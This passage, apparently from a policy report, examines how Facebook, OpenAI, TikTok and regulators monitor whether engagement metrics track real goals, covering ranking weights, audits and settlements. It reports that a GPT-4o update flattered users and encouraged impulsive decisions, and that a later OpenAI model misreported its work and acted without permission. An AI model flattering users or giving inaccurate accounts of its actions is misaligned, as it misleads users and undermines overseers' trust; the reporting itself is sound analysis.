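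The European Union could impose the largest penalty. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads or taken effective measures against them. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and names advertiser verification as one possible remedy. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year.

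If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. Meta's staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion when they compared the cost of fines with the income from scams. Annual revenue from "higher risk" scam ads was $7 billion by the documents' estimate, so the maximum fine would be more than one year of that revenue but less than two.

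## Company records on feeds and chat assistants

Meta's staff could usually recognise a fraudulent ad by looking at it. A decline in the quality of a feed or chatbot is harder to recognise, because people disagree about what a good one would do and the usual metrics may improve as quality falls. Leaked documents, court filings and company statements show how staff at Facebook, OpenAI and TikTok noticed such problems and how the companies responded.

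### Facebook's points for interaction

People commented on, liked and reshared fewer Facebook posts during 2017 than before, as Metz reported for CNN, and managers feared that users would eventually leave. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main ranked feed, would prioritise "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

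*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the points system behind the change, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on the relationship between the people involved.

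Without the multipliers, a puppy photo with 300 likes would score 300. A political post with 50 likes, 20 angry reactions and ten long comments would score 450, whether the comments were friendly or abusive.

The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the platform fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. About six months after launch, Facebook therefore had a measurement of the goal that conflicted with the proxy.

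Publishers and political parties had also begun to adapt. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a reason to complain because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, but Facebook's own researchers found the same pattern. In April 2019 they reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and explicitly attributed the increase to the new ranking. Another report that year found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

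Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how Facebook changed the weight of the angry reaction:

| Date | Points for an angry reaction | What staff found or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in spam and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 | Facebook kept the same weight for every emotion |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists linked angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts, but proposals to cut their weight worldwide failed |
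| 2020 | 1.5 | Research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their posts |
| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stopped treating anger as a sign of what users wanted |

Clicks on the angry face were a poor sign of what people wanted to see on Facebook, partly because Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click it on posts they disliked. Facebook's ranking then showed them more such posts. Replies may have caused a similar problem on X, where people often reply to posts they disagree with.

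An engineer who looked only at totals could easily have overlooked the weight Facebook gave to angry reactions. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned posts only about 3% as many points as likes. They did harm because they were concentrated on a small group of bad posts. After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. The concentration may also explain why activity didn't fall.

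Some of the delay was understandable, because employees pointed out that angry posts may be essential to protests against corrupt governments, and managers were reluctant to rank one emotion above another. But Facebook was already running experiments constantly, and managers could have learned much earlier, by testing a weight of zero, that the change would not reduce activity.

Reshares were harder to fix because they contributed more to the metric. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people through long chains of sharing. Staff later focused on a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to collect further comments and shares as they passed along such chains. In early tests, reducing this part slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in spring 2020.

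Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in her notes that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the same points metric that the change was meant to correct. If the points overvalue angry arguments, a fix that reduces those arguments will normally lower the total, so the rule would tend to block the most effective fixes. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political content.

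Even when teams had evidence and their managers' approval to act, a measure could fail because of its arithmetic. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a billion points would still have more than 900 after 20 halvings, so demotion didn't work on the posts that had spread furthest.

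A Facebook spokesperson responded, in a report carried by Canal Meio, that the company had tested several versions of the ranking and done significant research before launch. Andy Stone argued that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source. The experiments during the 2020 election support him to some extent, since removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes. The documents are good evidence that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers responded, but they don't establish that the ranking made users more polarised.

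Facebook's monitoring failed mainly because the researchers doing it lacked the authority to act. Surveys showed the problem within months, and the researchers had identified likely causes by 2019, but they could only propose changes to executives who also wanted the metric to rise.

### A chatbot update that users liked

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

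The company believes that the new signal, together with other changes to the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest criticism of a business plan 10 points and flattery 7, while users' clicks give the criticism 5 and the flattery 9. If clicks make up a fifth of the total reward, the criticism scores higher, by 9 to 7.4, but if they make up half, the flattery does, by 8 to 7.5. Engineers can therefore make several changes that each look harmless but together cause flattery to score higher than honesty.

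The reward may be only part of the explanation. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, did not test for it. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and usage, so they shared the bias of the signal that had helped train the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

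Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and reported that usage metrics also influenced the choice. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Of the versions OpenAI tested on users, one that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

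In the last check, a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to HH to judge how it behaved, and said it felt off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. In both accounts, people who understood the goal warned managers, who launched HH anyway because the user metrics were good.

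OpenAI therefore failed partly in what it measured and partly in how it compared the results. The impressions of a few expert testers were a rough measurement, but they were closer to the goal than another count of clicks. OpenAI had no agreed rule for when the impressions and the click counts disagreed, and the testers could not stop the launch.

OpenAI acted quickly once the model was public. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

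The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A/B tests that compare each version only with the one before can miss this kind of drift. A holdout on a much older model or a fixed test for sycophancy would be more likely to reveal it.

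Rare harms need a different kind of monitoring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and OpenAI couldn't have estimated this either because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. After August 2025 its safety staff analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. By the rule platforms use to plan tests, an A/B test would need about 2.3 million users in each group to detect a 10% rise in that share, even if staff classified every user correctly. OpenAI tested HH on what it called a small number of users.

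After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to give more weight to expert testers. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This probably reduced sycophancy, but the score is now part of the proxy, like Meta's survey answers, so OpenAI needs a separate check for it.

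OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces two tests, one for emotional reliance and one for conversations with people who may be delusional or manic. Neither test existed when OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5 to the public. On a scale where 1 means no answer broke OpenAI's rules, that version scored 0.51 on the first test and 0.27 on the second. An updated model scored 0.98 and 0.93 in October. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores overstate how often the August model failed in ordinary use and may make the improvement look larger than it was.

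Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is probably often the reason, but people also returned more to the version called HH than to the other versions, so the return rate doesn't show whether ChatGPT is helping people or flattering them.

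### Research on teenagers

Facebook and OpenAI asked users or testers about the goal, but the main accusation in the litigation over teenagers is that companies avoided finding out, or stopped asking when the answer was bad. Newly unredacted filings indicate that Meta rejected internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The same documents include a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health.

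A filing by school districts, made public in November 2025, describes a 2020 study called Project Mercury, which Meta's researchers conducted with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison than before. According to the filing, Meta then ended the work without publishing it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped because the method was flawed.

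Stone's objection has some merit, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The break also lasted only a week, and the result concerns Facebook users in general rather than teenagers. Still, the result was worrying enough to justify a better study. If Meta did not run one, it kept measuring teenagers' activity but learned less than it could have about the goal.

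TikTok's records describe a safety tool that had almost no effect when the company tested it. In October 2024 journalists read passages that Kentucky had tried to black out in its complaint against the company. The passages describe a feature that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. In TikTok's test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. The complaint alleges that the company did not return to the problem, and quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." In one document, TikTok instead measured the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company.

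If the complaint is accurate, TikTok correctly measured the tool's effect on teenagers but judged the tool by its effect on the company's reputation. TikTok responded that Kentucky had chosen misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context. The state did select the passages to support its case, but more context would not change the size of the reduction, which was 90 seconds a day.

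Witnesses made similar claims about Meta when a group of American states took it to trial in August 2026. The court heard that some of its safety tools were "designed to fail" (AFP, *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, a former safety engineer who had briefed Zuckerberg, testified that Meta followed a "don't ask, don't tell" policy on children's safety and that executives knew of the harm but were in no hurry to deal with it (Wilkins, *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*, 2026).

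Testimony about intentions is hard to check without the tools' test results. In *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record and progress on child safety and privacy. Meta settled the day after he began to testify, so the jury never decided which account to believe.

Juries had already ruled against Meta in two other cases. A New Mexico jury did so on 24 March 2026, and the next day jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). TikTok had settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff before that trial began. A verdict about one person establishes legal responsibility in that case, but it doesn't measure how a feed affects the average teenager.

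These cases also make internal studies legally riskier. Companies could rationally respond by avoiding such research and not disclosing what they know, and punishing them only for what their own researchers discover could make this response more common.

### Who could stop a launch

| Case | First warning about the goal | Correction | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's interaction points | User surveys about six months after launch | Angry reactions cut to zero two years later | Senior executives, including Zuckerberg |
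| GPT-4o update | Expert testers before launch | First fix after about three days, full withdrawal after about five | OpenAI's managers, while testers could only advise |
| Meta and well-being | Project Mercury in 2020 | No follow-up study, according to the filing | Meta's management, and later the courts |
| TikTok's time prompt | The company's own test | None, according to the complaint | TikTok's management |

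OpenAI's faster response doesn't necessarily mean that it was better run than Facebook. Anyone could recognise the flattery in a single conversation and post it online, and OpenAI had an earlier model ready to restore. Facebook's problem was harder to identify because the feed changed gradually and differed for each user, and teenagers' sleep or anxiety can worsen for many reasons. Technical difficulty explains little of the difference, since the Facebook employee who proposed lower weights for some emoji called it an easy fix, so Facebook spent nearly all of the two years deciding.

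The four cases can't show how often monitoring fails, because failures are much more likely than successes to become public. Suppose that companies plan 1,000 harmful changes and their checks stop 900 of them. If outsiders learn of half of the 100 failures but only 1% of the successes, they will know of 50 failures and nine successes. About 85% of the known cases would then be failures, even though the checks had worked 90% of the time. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs add to the imbalance because they have little reason to release memos about problems that staff fixed promptly.

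Some successes do become public. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was also better at completing difficult tasks and at writing, so OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage by cancelling it. All three parts of monitoring worked before the public had access to the model.

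OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1 is good evidence that poor results on behaviour can now block a launch at the company, at least when they concern deception or unauthorised actions. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy would block one, because users complain about deception but often reward flattery, so a flattering model would have better usage figures and a stronger case for release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

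## Staffing figures, evidence surveys and outside audits

Outsiders who want a say in whether a product is safe to release first need to know how thoroughly the company checks it. The most useful figure would be the ratio of the company's spending on goal monitoring to its spending on optimisation, but no large platform publishes this. The closest public figures are the number of content moderators and total spending on "safety and security", both of which include a lot of work that has little to do with goal monitoring.

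### What platforms disclose

The European Union makes large platforms report how many people moderate their content. In the first reports, from autumn 2023, TikTok listed 6,125 moderators and X listed 2,294. TikTok had roughly 134 million monthly users in the EU and X had 112 million, so TikTok had one moderator for every 22,000 users and X one for every 49,000. The comparison is rough because the companies count differently. X, for example, included people who also moderated content from outside the EU.

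Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained more detailed figures from X. Between Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 and the end of May 2023, X cut its trust and safety workforce by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of contracted moderators fell by only 12%, but the number of trust and safety engineers fell from 279 to 55. These engineers build the tools that find harmful content, so the total understates how much capacity X lost.

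Meta has occasionally disclosed its safety and security spending, which it put at more than $5 billion for 2021 and around $5 billion for 2023. Between those years, its research and development spending rose from $24.7 billion to $38.5 billion, and its capital spending from $19.2 billion to $28.1 billion. Safety and security spending was equivalent to about 20% of research and development spending in 2021 and about 13% in 2023. This is weak evidence about feeds, because the research budget also pays for headsets and Meta has not explained exactly what it counts as safety.

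Better accounts would still not answer the question, because moderation and goal monitoring are different jobs. A moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, and so has nothing to remove if a feed keeps a teenager awake until two in the morning with videos that all comply. Someone monitoring the goal would ask whether the teenager was glad to have watched them, and would need the authority to change the ranking if the answer was usually no.

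Headcount is also a poor measure of monitoring capacity. Three analysts with a holdout group, a survey of a few thousand people and the power to stop a launch could monitor a feed better than 3,000 moderators.

Companies would find the ratio hard to calculate. They use the same software for experiments to raise watch time and to check satisfaction, and the same data scientist may work on both in one week. Companies also have reasons to keep the ratio private, since a low one would help plaintiffs and a high one might worry investors. Regulators could ask for something easier to count: how many ranking changes a platform shipped in a quarter, how many it tested against a measurement kept out of training, and how many it then cancelled or reversed.

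### How much evidence schools ask for

The public figures for teaching software concern evidence rather than staffing. UNESCO's 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* cites a British survey in which 7% of education technology companies had run a randomised trial. It also cites a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states in which only 11% had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product.

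The two surveys cover different countries, but together they suggest that a company has little to gain from running a trial if nine in ten buyers don't ask for one. A trial costs money and may show that the product doesn't work.

In 2023 Instructure, an American education company, found that 26 of the 100 products American schools used most had published research that met at least one of the four levels of evidence in federal education law. The top level requires a well-run randomised trial, but the lowest requires only a reasoned case that the product should work and some effort to study it. The share with trial evidence is therefore at most 26%, and probably much lower.

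If the most popular products are also the best tested, counting products understates how well tested the average pupil's software is. But some of the evidence may be about older versions, as with Cognitive Tutor.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental health, children and elections. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The platforms write the assessments themselves, and the Act sets no numerical limit for any of the harms.

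An independent auditor then checks each year whether the platform has met its duties under the Act. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but must give it access to the relevant data and premises. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. On recommender systems, the auditors mainly checked whether platforms explain their main ranking criteria and let users choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, both of which a platform can do even if people regret using its feed.

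The duty to assess and reduce risks comes closer to goal monitoring but is harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that a platform held the right meetings and wrote the right documents, but judging whether autoplay harms sleep would require evidence that the platform may never have collected. Some first-round auditors also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, even though these were the duties where compliance was most in doubt.

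Researchers can fill part of this gap. Since October 2025, those approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal platform data to study these risks. They can look for harms that the platform did not choose to examine. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Commission has the most power. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already had the data to calculate both. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to change its basic design, for example by switching off infinite scroll after a while. TikTok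 rejected the findings.

The Commission made this preliminary finding two years after opening its investigation, and it only begins the stage in which the company can reply. The Act can force a platform to reconsider its basic design, but this process is far too slow to check individual ranking changes.

### A numerical target for housing ads

The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery system showed housing ads on Facebook to an audience whose mix by sex and race differed from the one the advertiser had chosen to target. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled in June 2022. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system that would reduce these differences.

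The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares a housing ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more in this group, because they have more chances to see any particular one. The actual audience is the people who saw the housing ad.

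In the settlement, "variance" means half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the times the ad appeared. This is different from variance in statistics. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of the ad's appearances go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, and moving a tenth of all appearances from women to men would reduce it to zero.

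Meta and the government agreed on the targets only after Meta had spent months developing the system, with monthly meetings to discuss its progress. If they had failed to agree by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case. This deadline gave Meta a strong reason to produce something that worked. But Meta knew better than the government what its system could achieve, which would have helped it negotiate targets it could meet.

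The resulting Variance Reduction System measures an ad's variance while the ad is running, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in the ad auction to bring the mix of people who see the ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta estimates race from people's surnames and where they live, and uses these estimates only in group totals.

Every four months, Meta had to report what share of its housing ads stayed within variance limits of 5% and 10%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked these reports. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The settlement excluded any firm that either side had already used in the case.

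Meta met every target in both periods covered by the table, which shows results for ads that appeared more than 1,000 times. The results come from Guidehouse's March and October 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

| Characteristic | Variance limit | Target share of ads within the limit | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
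| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated the shares independently and got exactly the same figures as Meta. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts, because Guidehouse used totals that Meta had prepared for each ad. To examine earlier steps, Guidehouse created artificial data and traced it through Meta's calculations.

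Although Guidehouse had limited access, its work with the artificial data helped to find a problem in Meta's own monitoring. While answering Guidehouse's questions about the results, Meta discovered a fault in the software that draws samples of the eligible audience. About 10% of the samples in late 2023 contained less than three quarters of the people requested, although Meta had designed the system to raise an alert if this happened in more than 1% of cases. Guidehouse concluded that the fault was too small to change the verdict. By mid-2024 the software was meeting its standard.

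### What the housing target left out

The settlement's goal was fair access to housing ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identify three ways Meta could meet the target without achieving that goal.

The target counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half of the appearances, so the variance against an evenly split audience is zero. The system can also reduce variance by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group. If 600 women and 400 men would have seen an ad, cutting the number of women to 400 removes all the variance, but no additional men see the ad.

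The target also gives every ad the same weight, however often it appears. Imana and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. They used about 33,000 American political ads, because Meta publishes spending and audience data for those. Under the 81% target for race, Meta may leave 19% of ads outside the 10% limit. If these were the ads shown most often, they would account for 79% of all appearances. The researchers did not find that Meta had chosen ads this way, but the published results don't rule it out, because Guidehouse reported shares of ads rather than shares of appearances.

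Imana and colleagues tested the system's effects by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for only one ad in each pair. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and may reject unlabelled ones, so the researchers used ads for other products, such as golf and insurance. They turned the system on by labelling one ad in each pair as housing.

The system worked as intended on race. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance exceeded 10% without the system and was below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of the pairs. These figures probably overstate the system's effect a little. The researchers couldn't see the true eligible mix, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look close to the target. However, the ads without the system were so far from the target that this is unlikely to explain the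 whole difference.

On average, ads using Meta's system reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both of the groups compared saw the ad less. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system, so fairness did not require this loss.

Guidehouse could not have found this loss from its regular data, which included nothing about costs. Under the settlement, it could request more information, but only what it needed to check the agreed targets. Imana and colleagues had no special access. Their 72 ads had a budget of $20 each, or $1,440 in total, which suggests that regulators could afford to run test ads alongside any formal audit. Small ads that run for one day may behave differently from large campaigns, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

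The same study gives the best evidence that the legal target affected ad delivery. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair-product ad under different labels. About 43–44% of its appearances went to Black users when it was labelled as a housing ad, compared with 55–60% when it was labelled as an employment or credit ad and 60–65% with no label. The voluntary version therefore changed delivery only slightly. This part of the study used a single ad with three audiences, but the difference between the required and voluntary versions is large.

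The settlement's process for dealing with missed targets was slow. Guidehouse's report on the period from May to August 2024 came out at the end of October. If Meta had missed a target, it would first have had to explain the cause and propose a remedy. The parties could begin formal dispute resolution only after two failures in a row, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. If the system had broken on 1 January, the case could have taken almost a year to reach a judge by this route.

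Williams (2023), in *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl*, confirmed to the court that the arrangement would end on 27 June 2026. The settlement allowed changes only if both sides agreed, and it did not require Meta to keep the system running after that date. Meta could have good reasons to keep it, since the law against housing discrimination still applies. But the regular outside checks were due to stop when Meta became free to change the system, which is when such checks are most valuable.

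### The 2026 agreement on teenagers

Two months later, Meta accepted much broader duties when it settled the states' case over teenagers. The states had accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use, according to the California Attorney General. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026, with payments of up to $17.2 billion over ten years. Meta has six months to change its products, so the main changes are not due until early 2027.

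JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) summarises the terms. Teenagers will generally have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also limit notifications at night and during school, hide like counts by default, strengthen its age checks and offer teenagers a feed without personalisation. Most of these duties last for ten years.

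An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can examine relevant data, systems and records, except legally privileged material, and can question staff. This is much better access than Guidehouse had. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the public gets summaries. The courts can enforce or change the terms. Individual teenagers and parents gain no new right to sue.

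A fixed limit should reduce teenagers' use more than the prompt TikTok tested, which lowered it by about 90 seconds a day. Meta (2026) says teenagers can't turn the new limits off. The limits will mainly affect heavy users, since the teenagers in TikTok's test averaged less than two hours a day on that app. This focus is sensible if heavy users suffer most of the harm.

But the limit applies to time on two apps, while the goal is less compulsive use and better health. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. With the new limit, this could become two hours on each. Meta would comply and the auditor would confirm it, but the teenager would still spend four hours a day on social media. Meta has a commercial interest in saying that the protections will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, but it is probably right.

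A 15-year-old who gets past an age check by registering as an adult may escape the limits, and is also left out of any statistics on how well they work. If stricter limits lead more teenagers to lie about their age, the average use recorded on teenage accounts will fall by more than teenagers' actual use.

Greene (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the agreement is bad for all internet users, especially teenagers. One harm to adults is that a platform can't reliably identify teenagers without also checking some adults' ages. Teenagers lose time that some of them spend on friendships or support they can't get elsewhere. An audit that checks only whether the limits are in force will not show whether the benefits outweigh these harms.

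Researchers could learn more from surveys that Meta doesn't control. If the limits end at a particular age, researchers could compare the sleep, mood and total screen time of people just below that age with those of people just above it. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so a clear difference would be good evidence of what the limits do. The attorneys general could fund such a study for a tiny fraction of the settlement.

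### When the compliance measure becomes a proxy

| | Digital Services Act audits | Housing-ads settlement | 2026 agreement on teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | A firm the platform chooses and pays | A firm Meta proposed and paid, with the government's consent | An independent auditor who reports to state attorneys general |
| Timing | Every year, with no end date | Every four months for four years | Ten years for most duties |
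| Access | Relevant data and premises | Totals for each ad, with a right to request more | Relevant data, systems, records and staff |
| Power to compel change | The European Commission can fine up to 6% of worldwide revenue | A court, after reports and talks | Courts can enforce or change the terms |

The housing settlement had the most frequent checks, but even those were slow for an automated platform. At the rate YouTube reports for its software agents, a team would run about 1,700 experiments in the four months between checks. The schedule still worked because the housing system adjusted ads continuously and the reviewer only had to check the results. Regulators could divide the work the same way elsewhere if they can specify a target that a computer can measure.

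That condition is also the main weakness. Once a law or settlement specifies a number, the number becomes a proxy that the company will want to meet as cheaply as possible. Meta, for example, met the housing target while the ads in the independent test reached fewer people.

The objection is a good reason to be careful with compliance targets, but not to abandon them. Delivery of the test ads was much closer to the intended mix under the binding target than under Meta's voluntary version. A vaguer duty, such as the EU's risk assessments, is harder to game but also harder to enforce, because nobody can say exactly when a company has failed to meet it.

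Regulators can reduce the problem by measuring some things the company is not trying to improve. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people an ad reaches, setting separate targets for large and small ads, and checking whether the ads that miss the limit are mostly large ones. The company would find it harder to prepare for an inspection if it couldn't recognise the test ads.

Regulators also need a way to change the target when it stops working. The housing settlement fixed its measure for four years unless Meta agreed to change it, so the Justice Department could not have added a measure of reach on its own after the independent test revealed the loss. The courts supervising the 2026 agreement can modify its terms, but their decision may depend on whether anyone measures teenagers' sleep and total screen time as well as Meta's compliance.
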